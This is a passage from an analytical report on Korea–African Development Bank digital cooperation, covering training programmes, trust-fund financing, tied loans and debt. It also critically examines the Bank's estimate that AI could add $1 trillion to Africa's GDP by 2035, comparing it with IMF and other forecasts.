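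An institute can train people for decades and employ local teachers, who can adapt the courses to Tanzanian needs. But Tanzania will have to repay the loan and pay salaries every year, whether or not the graduates stay in public service. Building an institute also takes time. Kenya borrowed about $95 million from the EDCF for a science and technology institute at Konza, near Nairobi, which KAIST helped to design. The planners expected the first students in 2022 but missed that date by at least two years. NIA could train several groups of Tanzanian officials before the country's own institute opens, and some of them might later teach there.

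### Whether short courses change what ministries do

NIA publishes attendance figures for its courses, but these don't measure whether anyone worked differently afterwards. Studies of other training have found mixed but fairly encouraging results.

In 2008 the World Bank's evaluators reviewed training that the bank had financed. Most participants learned something, but the training strengthened their organisations only about half the time. The usual reasons for failure were that the course did not match the organisation's needs or that participants lacked the money and support to apply what they had learned.

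Randomised trials show that even very short training can work. In an experiment across 1,818 Brazilian municipalities, Hjort and colleagues (2021) invited randomly chosen mayors to a brief session about research on reminder letters for taxpayers. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a municipality sent such letters by about 10 percentage points. In Pakistan, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen used a lottery to choose which deputy ministers would learn to judge evidence about cause and effect. The trained officials were roughly twice as likely to choose a policy that trials supported.

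Azulai and colleagues (2020) added a module on solving everyday problems at work to regular courses for Ghana's civil servants. They found better working culture and performance 6 to 18 months later.

The Brazilian mayors learned about one cheap measure that they had the power to introduce. A five-day tour of Korea's entire digital government is much less focused, and managers who want to copy what they saw may lack the budget or authority. NIA would probably get better results from a course about one task, such as listing a ministry's computer systems and practising how to restore them from a backup. Participants could then do the work in their own countries with a Korean adviser on call.

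It also matters who attends the training. Søreide, Tostensen and Skage (2012) studied travel allowances in Ethiopia, Malawi and Tanzania and found that the payments can influence who travels and how often. Officials may want a free week in Seoul whatever the training covers. The Bank could ask ministries to nominate people who already run a relevant project, and to send an engineer with each manager.

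### When trained people leave

If 15 percent of trained staff left each year, about 12 of Mozambique's 20 drone pilots would remain after three years and about 9 after five. Engineers are probably harder to keep than managers, because a bank or mobile operator can use their skills and pay more for them. Their training isn't always lost to the country, since some will join local companies that work for the government. But if nobody left at a ministry understands a system, the ministry will struggle to supervise the company that maintains it.

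Some governments make trainees sign a bond, a promise to stay for a set period or repay the cost. Singapore bonds its public service scholars for four to six years. A bond that long would be unreasonable after a five-day course, and a private employer can pay off a trainee's bond.

Training several people from the same office is cheaper and probably works better. Requiring them to write instructions and teach colleagues probably works better too. NIA already does some of this at its centres. Hosts must name the administrators in their applications, and NIA trains administrators from existing centres.

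Better pay can also help. From 2004 Malawi used donors' money to raise the pay of many health workers by about half, and the number of professional health workers grew by 53 percent in five years. The programme also expanded training, so higher pay was not the only cause. A ministry could do something similar for a few dozen engineers at a much lower cost, but it would need to fund their salaries after the donors left.

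## How a joint idea would be paid for

NIA can probably pay for a short course out of its own budget, but a national data exchange needs a lender. Neither the Bank nor NIA has announced any money for work under their letter, so a joint idea would have to go through the Bank's ordinary process and compete with its other projects.

### From a request to a loan

Suppose an agriculture ministry wants a data exchange to check farmers' subsidy claims against the land registry. The ministry needs about $600,000 for a feasibility study and, if the study is favourable, $20 million to build the system.

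The ministry first has to convince the country's finance ministry, which normally handles dealings with the Bank and would have to repay any loan. NIA can help describe the system but can't make the request. Many ideas probably fail at this stage, because a finance minister who can borrow for only a few projects may choose to fund a road instead.

The next step is a proposal to the KOAFEC Trust Fund, which would normally need a sponsor among the Bank's staff and Korea's agreement. Korea pays for a similar fund at the Asian Development Bank, where the Korean government reviews each application and approves the amount, according to NDC Partnership's *Republic of Korea e-Asia and Knowledge Partnership Fund (EAKPF)*. The government probably has a similar say over KOAFEC grants. The African Development Bank's evaluators found in 2013 that donors often replied late.

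The Bank does not appear to publish a maximum for KOAFEC grants, but they are small. The Guardian (Nigeria) reported that the fund had received $108 million and financed 203 projects by the end of 2022. That is about $530,000 per project, or less if some of the money was unspent. The recent grants for drones in Mozambique and for Sierra Leone's data embassy were both below $1 million. The African Water Facility (2026), another fund that the Bank hosts, caps funding at €1 million per project. A request for a $600,000 study would therefore be normal, but the fund would not grant the whole $20 million.

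Formal approval can take just two weeks. The African Development Bank's *Youth Entrepreneurship and Innovation Multidonor Trust Fund (YEI MDTF)* (2019) records a $5 million grant that was sent to the directors on 7 November 2019 and was considered approved on 21 November because nobody had objected.

The slow steps come before and after the consultants' study. Once the grant agreement is in place, someone has to hire the consultants, usually through a tender. They would then check whether the land records are good enough to use, compare designs and estimate running costs. If the government still wants the system, the loan needs appraisal, a board vote and often ratification.

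A rough guess is three months to write the proposal, three for approval, three to six to hire consultants, nine for the study, six to twelve for appraisal and the board's vote, and six to twelve more before the first payment. That adds up to between two and a half and nearly four years, so if a ministry asked in January 2027, construction money would arrive between the middle of 2029 and late 2030. The letter's initial term ends early in that range, in September 2029.

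A low-income country would normally borrow from the African Development Fund. Donors refill the Fund every three years, and the Bank adds repayments on old loans and money from its ordinary lending, according to allAfrica's *5 Key Questions About the African Development Fund*. Each country can draw only a limited amount in a cycle, so borrowing for a data exchange would leave less for power lines or clinics. Richer members borrow from the Bank itself, at interest rates closer to the market's.

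### Borrowing from Korea as well

The government could also apply to the EDCF, which the Export-Import Bank of Korea runs for the finance ministry. The EDCF has lent alongside the Bank before. In October 2016 Korea reaffirmed a plan to lend $155 million this way in four countries, according to Pinsent Masons' *South Korea commits to new investment funding for projects in Africa*. Tanzania was to get $50 million for power transmission, Ethiopia $50 million for agro-industrial parks, Uganda $30 million for farming and forestry, and Kenya up to $25 million for water. None of these was a digital project, and a $20 million data exchange would have been smaller than any of them.

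Two lenders can finance a project jointly, paying for the same contracts under one set of rules, or in parallel, each paying for separate contracts under its own rules. In parallel co-financing, the Bank might pay for training and for connecting district offices while the EDCF bought the servers. This arrangement spares the lenders long negotiations and lets Korea keep its own rules on who may bid. But if the EDCF's purchase were a year late, the ministry would have trained staff without servers for them to run.

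A loan also needs further work after Korea approves it. The Export-Import Bank approved its loan for Tanzania's AI institute in August 2026, but the two sides still had to complete the loan agreement when they met in Seoul in September, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026).

Korea's finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, has influence at several points on this route. Koo's ministry oversees the EDCF and signed the letter on strengthening the trust fund, and Koo is also Korea's governor at the Bank, allAfrica reports. A project the ministry supports could move quickly, but NIA belongs to a different ministry and would have to win that support.

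Private investment could pay for some projects in place of public borrowing. A private company might build a data centre that earns fees, and the Bank is promoting a Pan-African Guarantee Platform to share the risk with such investors. But a land registry earns too little to attract them.

### What Korea has paid into the trust fund

The Bank's board approved the fund on 15 October 2007 with $5 million for five years, allAfrica reported. Korea has since added money in rounds, including $18 million for 2017 and 2018 that brought the total to $78 million, according to Ships & Ports. The total was $108 million at the end of 2022, which implies that Korea paid about $30 million from 2019 to 2022, or $7.5 million a year. In the 2023 agreement in Busan, Korea promised $4.6 million for that year and $24 million for 2024 and 2025 together.

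Adding the promised $28.6 million to $108 million gives $136.6 million. The Bank's figure for 31 May 2026 is $132.82 million, and no source explains the $3.8 million gap. Korea probably did not send the difference to another fund, because The Asia Business Daily's *Government Provides $6 Billion Financial Support to Africa Over Two Years* (2023) assigns both parts of the promised sum, $4.6 million and $24 million, to Korea's trust fund at the Bank.

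The simplest explanation is that part of the last instalment was late or smaller than planned. The $108 million may instead have already included the $4.6 million for 2023, in which case adding the remaining $24 million gives $132 million, close to the total the Bank reports. Either way, Korea has paid at least 97 percent of the combined total, and it had probably paid little or nothing for 2026 by the end of May.

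The trust fund's $24 million was only 0.4 percent of Korea's Busan package for Africa. The Asia Business Daily reports that the package was worth $6 billion over two years, including $1.5 billion from the EDCF and $4.3 billion to support exports to Africa. Another $17 million was for the Knowledge Sharing Program, through which Korea advises other governments on policy. That program might suit NIA's advisory work better than the trust fund, because its purpose is advice and it doesn't have to lead to a loan.

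Adding up these packages could overstate how much Korea spends. In 2018 Korea announced $5.6 billion over two years, including $600 million for energy, according to Gbadeyanka, while The Asia Business Daily puts the same package at $5 billion. In 2021 Korea and the Bank agreed on a $600 million energy framework, which could be the same $600 million. Most of the money in such packages is also offered as loans, which Korea pays out only if African governments and companies apply.

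### Testing the leverage claim

The Bank says the trust fund's grants have brought in many times their value, but it changed the figures shortly before the conference. It published the first version on 12 August 2026, in an announcement carried by allAfrica, and the second on 3 September, in *Korea and Africa Chart New Course on AI and Digital Infrastructure* (2026). Each ratio in the table is an amount divided by $50 million.

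| Date of the Bank's statement | Preparation support | Investment pipeline | Financing mobilised | Pipeline ratio | Financing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2026 | About $50 million | Over $4 billion | About $2 billion | 80 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| 3 September 2026 | About $50 million | Over $6 billion | About $4 billion | 120 to 1 | 80 to 1 |

The grants cannot have produced $2 billion of new financing in three weeks. The $50 million and the Bank's figures for start-ups, businesses and jobs did not change. Both of the larger totals rose by about $2 billion, as they would if the Bank had added one or more fully financed programmes to its list. Alternatively, the Bank may have used an old list in August and then corrected it. It has not published a reason.

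The Bank also changed its wording. In August it wrote of a "pipeline", which can include projects that nobody has agreed to finance. After the conference it wrote that the $50 million had helped finance more than 40 operations and programmes worth over $6 billion, and had mobilised at least $4 billion in "additional" financing. The Bank does not define "additional", so the $4 billion could be part of the $6 billion or separate from it.

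The ratios also depend on what counts as the cost. Korea has paid in $132.82 million, but the Bank divides by only the part that went to technical assistance and project preparation. Dividing the September totals by the full amount gives 45 to 1 and 30 to 1. That measure is probably too harsh, since nobody expected a course for entrepreneurs to lead to a loan.

Even a correct ratio would not show that the grants caused the investment. Suppose the fund gives $500,000 each to ten projects, and each later receives a $40 million loan. The fund can report $400 million from $5 million, a ratio of 80 to 1. But if nine of the ten governments had already decided to build and would have found another way to pay for the study, the grants led to only $40 million of new investment, a ratio of 8 to 1. If all ten would have gone ahead anyway, the ratio is zero. This kind of overstatement is a real risk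 because fund managers have good reason to choose projects that already look likely to get a loan.

Other donors may be claiming credit for the same investment. Preparation commonly costs 5 to 10 percent of a large infrastructure project. At 120 dollars of investment per dollar of grants, the Korean grants amount to about 0.8 percent of the investment, so others probably paid for most of the preparation. If every contributor reports the full value of a power line, the line is counted more than once across their results.

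There is still a good case for preparation grants. Governments are reluctant to spend scarce money on studies for projects that may never happen, but lenders will not approve a project without a study. A good study can also stop a bad project. If the consultants found that the land records were too poor for a data exchange, they would save the government most of $20 million, though the study would add nothing to the fund's ratio.

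The Bank could make its claim much easier to check by publishing the list of 40 operations, with the date of each grant, the date the government or lender first committed to the project, and the names of everyone who paid to prepare it. Evaluators could then compare projects that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one.

### The action plan for 2027 and 2028

NIA's most likely source of early funding is the action plan that ministers adopted in Seoul. allAfrica reports that the plan has thirteen initiatives in five areas, but the Bank's summary does not list the areas or every initiative. The summary describes about ten projects, or twelve if those covering two countries are counted twice, and does not mention NIA in any of them.

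Several projects would suit NIA well. Its experience is closest to the urban digital governance project in Kenya, where Korea has already discussed a cooperation centre, and to The Gambia's programme for AI talent. NIA could also help with the data behind new agricultural systems in Zimbabwe and Angola. An agency in Egypt is to introduce AI at African supreme audit institutions, the bodies that check government spending. Auditors need clean, matching records from many ministries, and NIA knows a lot about these, partly from its own failures.

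NIA is a weaker match for the other projects. A smart-city platform for Kigali needs software skills that NIA has, but Korea's land ministry runs its own smart-city programme for foreign governments and may want the work. Telemedicine in Central Africa would need a health agency in the lead, and the Digital Water Academy in Egypt needs water engineers. The plan for Zambia and Rwanda combines digital infrastructure with electricity, and NIA does not build power lines.

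Of the thirteen initiatives, Sierra Leone's data embassy is the first known to have received money. If the trust fund gave every initiative the same $750,000, the total would be $9.75 million, less than Korea has recently paid in per year. The fund can therefore afford to study the whole plan but not to build it. NIA would do well to approach the governments involved now, while they are still deciding what the studies should cover.

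### The K-AI Package and cloud vouchers

Korea would like to supply much of what those studies recommend through its K-AI Package, which bundles data centres and power with applications. A data centre is useless without reliable power, so buying the parts together can prevent expensive mistakes. But bundling makes prices hard to compare, and a government that needs only an application may have to pay for a data centre too. Asking for a separate price for each part would solve most of these problems.

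Korea's government also plans to combine the K-AI Package with loans from the EDCF and advice from the Knowledge Sharing Program to help Korean companies win follow-up projects and invest in Africa, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026). Under this plan, Korean experts would advise a ministry, a Korean loan would pay for the system, and a Korean company would probably build it. Nothing published places NIA's letter in this sequence, but the kind of advice NIA gives would fit the first step.

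Korea has not announced the value of its "K-AI Cloud Vouchers", the number of African start-ups that will get them or the companies that will provide the computing. The action plan's computing credits for AI start-ups may be the same scheme under another name.

Vouchers are useful because a new company often needs expensive computing before it has any customers. They also bring the computing provider future customers. A start-up that uses $1,000 of computing a month has to begin paying in the eleventh month of a $10,000 voucher, and by then moving to another provider may mean rewriting its software. American cloud companies also give away credits to gain customers. A start-up can protect itself by using common, portable tools from the beginning.

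Korean makers of AI chips may benefit too. iNews24 reported that two of them, FuriosaAI and Rebellions, attended an investment briefing that the Export-Import Bank held during the conference. Both compete with much larger American companies, and data centres in Africa would give them buyers outside Korea.

### Korean companies and African minerals

Korean officials, including Hwang Ki-yeon at the Export-Import Bank, are open about these commercial aims. Seoul Shinmun reports that the Korean government arranged one-to-one meetings for 22 companies at the conference. The African Development Bank also helps Korean companies pursue these aims. In May 2026 it held a seminar for 70 Korean companies and institutions on project preparation, procurement and working with its trust funds, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank and Korean Partners Promote Business Opportunities* (2026).

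That is legitimate. The Bank wants many bidders because competition lowers prices, and Korea is one of its owners. A conflict of interest arises when the same country writes the specification, lends the money and supplies the equipment.

Minerals are another motive for Korea, which has large battery makers and few mines of its own. The Export-Import Bank's new agreement with the African Development Bank covers supply chains for critical minerals and should give Korean companies more chances to join large projects, according to Choi (2026) in *Korea Eximbank expands Africa financing in AI, critical minerals*.

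Sidi Ould Tah told journalists in Seoul that Africa wanted to develop local manufacturing rather than remain a supplier of raw materials, according to allAfrica's *South Korea, Africa Pledge Deeper Ai Partnership to Accelerate Continent's Digital Transformation* (2026). But a Korean company might find it cheaper to ship the minerals to a plant it already owns. Although the two sides have agreed on the subject, they probably haven't agreed on where the profitable work will take place.

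No published information connects the NIA letter to minerals, and NIA's staff are unlikely to raise them. But any Korean loan can arouse public suspicion. In June 2024 Tanzania's government had to deny reports that it had pledged minerals and part of its waters as security for a $2.5 billion Korean loan package.

### Tied loans and debt

The KOAFEC Trust Fund began with an untied grant, although Korean institutions have carried out some of its projects. EDCF loans have often tied borrowers to Korean suppliers by requiring a Korean lead contractor. Korea aimed to untie 75 percent of its bilateral aid by 2015 but fell well short. The OECD has repeatedly urged it to untie more of its aid.

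Tying usually raises prices because fewer companies can bid. In a 1991 study for the OECD, Catrinus Jepma estimated the extra cost at 15 to 30 percent. The estimate is old and does not come from Korean software contracts, but the reason behind it still applies.

A tied loan can still be a good deal. Suppose the data exchange would cost $20 million in an open tender and $25 million from a Korean supplier. The EDCF lends the $25 million at 0.1 percent interest, with no repayments for ten years and 30 equal yearly repayments after that. At a discount rate of 5 percent, which the IMF and the World Bank use to judge how cheap a loan is, the loan costs the government about $8.2 million in today's money, or about 33 cents per dollar borrowed. A commercial loan for the cheaper system at 5 percent interest would cost $20 million in today's money, and most African governments pay more than 5 percent.

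The comparison changes if the country can get similar terms without the Korean tie, for example from the African Development Fund. It would then borrow only $20 million, at a cost of about $6.6 million today, and the tie would cost it $1.6 million. The tie can also lead to lock-in, and the ministry would have to pay the higher upkeep costs without a cheap loan.

Even cheap loans add to a government's debt, and Zambia defaulted in 2020, Ghana in 2022 and Ethiopia in 2023. A government collects taxes in its own currency but usually repays foreign lenders in another, so if its currency loses half its value, the repayments double in local terms. A data exchange earns little foreign money to cover them, although it can save some by stopping fraudulent claims. The African Development Fund has long offered grants to countries at high risk of debt distress, and these countries should probably ask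 for those first. Grants from the KOAFEC Trust Fund add no debt either, but the loan that follows a successful study does.

allAfrica reports that Korea has promised to follow each country's priorities and leave it free to work with other partners, which answers some of these worries. The promise matters to governments that already buy equipment from China or cloud services from American companies, because they could accept Korean help without having to stop.

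The promise, as the Bank reported it, leaves a country free to choose other partners but does not cover procurement. A country could take Korean money for its data centre and French money for its payment system, and still have to buy the data centre from a Korean company. A finance ministry could find out how much freedom the promise gives it by asking for an EDCF loan that companies from any country can compete for, or for joint co-financing under the Bank's procurement rules.

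## The estimate that AI could add one trillion dollars to Africa's economy

In support of its work with NIA, the Bank cites an estimate that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2035. The figure is the best case in *Africa's AI Productivity Gain*, a study by the consulting firm Bazara Tech that the Bank released in December 2025. It is probably much too high for 2035.

According to the African Development Bank's *Africa’s Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (2025), Bazara Tech worked under a digital working group of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes Korea. The Bank did not say there who paid for the study. WeeTracker's *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost* (2025) describes it as "bank-commissioned", so the Bank probably paid, perhaps with a donor's money.

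In the study, the African Development Bank (2025) asks development lenders and donors to put $4 billion into a new AI fund by December 2026, and tells G20 governments that helping Africa would be an investment rather than charity. The Bank therefore had a reason to prefer a large estimate, though that doesn't make the estimate wrong. Ousmane Fall, who later signed the NIA letter, helped promote the study when it came out.

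### How Bazara Tech reached $1 trillion

Bazara Tech expects AI to add $25 trillion to the world economy by 2035. It calculated the $1 trillion figure for Africa by setting the continent's share of that gain at 4 percent, according to theGBJournal's *Artificial Intelligence could generate up to US $1 trillion in additional GDP* (2025).

The consultants added this to a baseline, their forecast of Africa's GDP if reforms and investment continue at their present pace. The baseline for 2035 is $4.23 trillion in constant 2015 dollars, which exclude inflation since 2015. AI would raise the total to $5.23 trillion, an increase of 23.6 percent, which the study rounds to 24 percent.

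The Bank describes $1 trillion as nearly a third of Africa's current output, which implies that the continent now produces just over $3 trillion a year. For AI to add $1 trillion over ten years, annual growth would have to rise from about 3.3 percent to about 5.5 percent. The 3.3 percent baseline looks reasonable, since the UN Economic Commission for Africa puts average growth from 2000 to 2023 at 3.5 percent.

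Five sectors account for 58 percent of the gain, or about $580 billion: agriculture ($200 billion), wholesale and retail trade ($140 billion), manufacturing ($90 billion), finance ($80 billion) and health ($70 billion). These amounts are portions of the trillion-dollar estimate, not separate evidence for it. If Bazara Tech had assigned Africa 2 percent of the global gain, agriculture's portion would have fallen to $100 billion even with the same information about farming.

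The total also seems to rely on the 4 percent share instead of forecasts of how many African firms will use AI and how much each will gain from it. Adoption appears in the study mainly as a goal, a rise of 30 percentage points among smaller firms and public services between 2028 and 2032.

The estimate therefore depends mostly on that share. Bazara Tech called it a "fair share", but Africa produces just under 3 percent of the world's output today. A 3 percent share of the gain would be $750 billion. The consultants thus assumed that Africa will gain more from AI, relative to its size, than the rest of the world. They reasoned that poorer economies have more room to catch up, provided that governments and investors act decisively. In their scenario where pilot projects multiply but stay small, Africa gets only 1 percent, or $250 billion.

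The $25 trillion is also hard to check, because theGBJournal names no source for it. It looks like an extension of older forecasts, such as the $15.7 trillion by 2030 that the consulting firm PwC published in 2017. BCG's *Advancing Africa's Digital and AI Future Through Investment* still repeats that figure. If the $25 trillion is in today's dollars, converting it to 2015 prices would cut Africa's gain by about a quarter.

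The study also estimates that governments would collect $150 billion a year in new tax. That is 15 percent of the gain, close to the average share of their economies that African governments collect in tax. But much of the gain would go to small farms and informal shops, which pay little tax.

### What the Bank says the figure means

In one release from the Seoul conference, carried by allAfrica, the Bank wrote that AI could add $1 trillion "by 2035". The study's two GDP figures show that this is the increase in output in the year 2035 alone, though the phrase could also be read as a total over ten years. In that case, if the gains grew steadily, output in 2035 would be only about $180 billion higher.

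In its release on the KAIST letter, published on allAfrica as *African Development Bank, Kaist Sign Agreement to Advance Africa's Digital Transformation* (2026), the Bank described the estimate differently, as a trillion dollars "from 2035" representing "nearly 4 percent in additional growth". "From 2035" is reasonable if the higher output lasts, but the 4 percent is probably a mistake. A single gain of 4 percent would be worth about $170 billion, and four extra percentage points of growth every year for a decade would be worth about $2 trillion. Neither matches the $1 trillion estimate. The Bank most likely confused growth with Africa's 4 percent share of the global gain.

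### The five conditions and the NIA letter

Bazara Tech made the one-trillion-dollar gain conditional on progress in data, computing power, skills, trust and capital. It scored African countries on each, and the average across all five was 32 out of 100, against 68 for the G20 countries in the comparison. The table shows Africa's scores, some of the study's targets for 2030, and what the NIA letter might supply.

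| Condition | Africa's score | Target for 2030 | What the NIA letter could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 45 | 60 national and regional data catalogues | Advice on a few catalogues or datasets |
| Computing power | 22 | Four regional "data embassies" | Very little; the two sides "may" explore infrastructure |
| Skills | 29 | 30,000 machine-learning engineers | Short courses for managers and engineers |
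| Trust | 36 | AI laws in 20 countries | Advice on data rules |
| Capital | 28 | $5 billion for growing companies | The Bank's help in finding money for projects |

The letter is most relevant to data and skills, and its work on data governance also bears on trust. NIA's part would be small even in these areas. About 760 people a year attended its courses and forums on digital government from 2016 to 2023. If Africans took every place for the three years of the letter, about 2,300 would attend, equal to 8 percent of the study's target for engineers. They would also be officials spending a few days in Seoul, which is too short to train them as engineers.

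The gap in capital is wider. Korea's total payments into the KOAFEC Trust Fund since 2007 come to less than 3 percent of the $5 billion. The AI 10 Billion Initiative, for which UNDP cites the same study, is more likely than the letter to provide large sums.

The letter also shouldn't be credited with a share of the trillion dollars in proportion to its work. Bazara Tech argued that the five conditions produce gains only when they improve together. A ministry without engineers, for example, can do little with a well-labelled crop dataset. Bazara Tech also argued that the gain shrinks if only eight or ten countries become ready.

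The study's first deadlines have arrived, including a December 2026 target for breaking ground on two data embassies. In November, the Bank had only just announced funding for a feasibility study of one in Sierra Leone.

### What other economists estimate

*Unlocking the Potential*, by International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), estimates AI's effect on sub-Saharan Africa sector by sector. It multiplies each sector's size relative to GDP by the share of its tasks that AI affects, the share of firms or workers using AI, and the saving on each task.

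Suppose a sector makes up a tenth of the economy, AI can help with half of its tasks, 10 percent of its firms use AI, and AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 30 percent. Using AI in that sector then raises national productivity by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.15 percent. If twice as many firms used AI, the gain would double.

The IMF economists found that, under present conditions, AI would raise the region's productivity by only 0.2 percent over ten years. GDP would rise by 0.4 percent, because firms would also invest more. By their measure, AI can do little in about 77 percent of African jobs, many of them on farms, and fewer than 10 percent of people use it. Global Issues' *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026), an article about this research, calls the 0.2 percent "little more than a rounding error", but gives it as the effect on GDP rather than productivity.

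The economists also worked out a favourable case. They added 0.3 percentage points for AI spreading into more sectors, 0.8 for adoption at the rates of richer economies and 0.8 for better farming. Productivity then rises by 2.1 percent and GDP by about 4 percent.

Applying the IMF's range to the Bank's baseline for the whole continent gives a gain of roughly $17 billion to $170 billion in 2035. The Bank's $1 trillion estimate is about six times the top of that range. Leaving out North Africa does not explain the gap. Schindler and colleagues cite a similar exercise for a group of regions that includes North Africa, in which the highest gain for any country was 2.2 percent.

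The two approaches differ most over whether poor or rich countries gain more. Bazara Tech assumed that poor countries would gain more. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) used a model of the world economy and found that AI could raise growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income countries, because rich countries have more office work, better infrastructure and easier access to data. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025) studied 56 economies and also traced differences in growth to the mix of industries and to how prepared each country was.

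PwC's 2017 forecast falls between the IMF's and the Bank's. According to the UN Economic Commission for Africa, PwC expected AI to add 5.6 percent to the GDP of Africa, Oceania and developing Asia by 2030. That is close to Bazara Tech's scenario of stalled pilot projects, in which $250 billion would raise African GDP by 6 percent.

Some published claims go well beyond the Bank's. Brookings' *Foresight Africa 2025 2030 Chapter 5* (2025) suggests that AI could double African growth rates by 2035. The MIT Kuo Sharper Center cites $2.9 trillion by 2030, from GSMA, the mobile operators' association. That amount nearly equals Africa's current annual output and is not a credible gain in so short a time.

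### Why the trillion looks too high

Africa's record is the best reason to doubt the estimate. Over the past 25 years, gains in how efficiently sub-Saharan Africa uses its labour and capital have added only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth, according to IMF figures reported by Businessfront. The gains were that small even though mobile phones and the internet spread across the continent during the same period. AI would have to add about eight times as much for the estimate to hold.

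There is also less time than the ten-year average suggests. If the gains start only in 2030, annual growth would have to be more than four percentage points higher for the next five years to reach the same total. In November 2026 the Bank warned that Africa was getting only limited benefits from the global boom in AI investment (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*). Camara (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle*, reported a similar message from the Bank under a headline about gaining $1 trillion.

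Skills may matter more than access to the technology. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) argue that countries need enough educated people to absorb AI, and that policy should make AI cheaper to learn and use as well as easier to obtain. Some Africans could also lose their jobs to AI. Schindler and colleagues estimate that about 13 percent of the region's jobs are at significant risk of replacement.

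### Whether faster AI progress changes the answer

The IMF's low figure is probably too cautious. Its measure of which jobs AI can affect builds on a 2021 index, and AI systems can do far more now. The usual assumption of a 30 percent saving per task may also be out of date, because Schindler and colleagues cite newer studies that found gains of almost 60 percent for programmers.

Simple AI tools have also had large reported effects in Africa. Farmers who received AI advice by text message had crop yields 16.6 percent higher than those of a matched group. In Nigerian secondary schools, six weeks of tutoring with a chatbot produced learning gains equal to about two years of schooling. These results come from particular projects, and a national programme could do worse. But such tools run on ordinary phones or in existing classrooms, so they could spread well before a country has its own data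 centres.

In April 2026 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that AI's effect was not yet visible in global economic data, according to IANS's *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026). This is weak evidence against a later surge, because firms need time to reorganise around a new technology and statistics are published with a delay.

The Bank's projected gain for Africa, 24 percent of GDP, is larger than even a bullish forecast for the United States. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) estimates that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. Over a decade that is about 9 percent, or perhaps 15 percent of GDP with the extra investment that would follow.

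The best argument for the $1 trillion estimate is that the $25 trillion estimate for the whole world may be too low. If AI added $50 trillion to the world economy by 2035, Africa would need only 2 percent of the gain, which is less than its present share of world output, though it might not get even that. The MIT Kuo Sharper Center argues that the value goes to those who control the data and computing power. When a Kenyan company pays an American one for AI, the fee counts towards American output. A better model can reach a phone in Lagos on the day a company releases it, but building power lines and training people takes years, so faster progress could leave Africa with a smaller share of a much larger gain.
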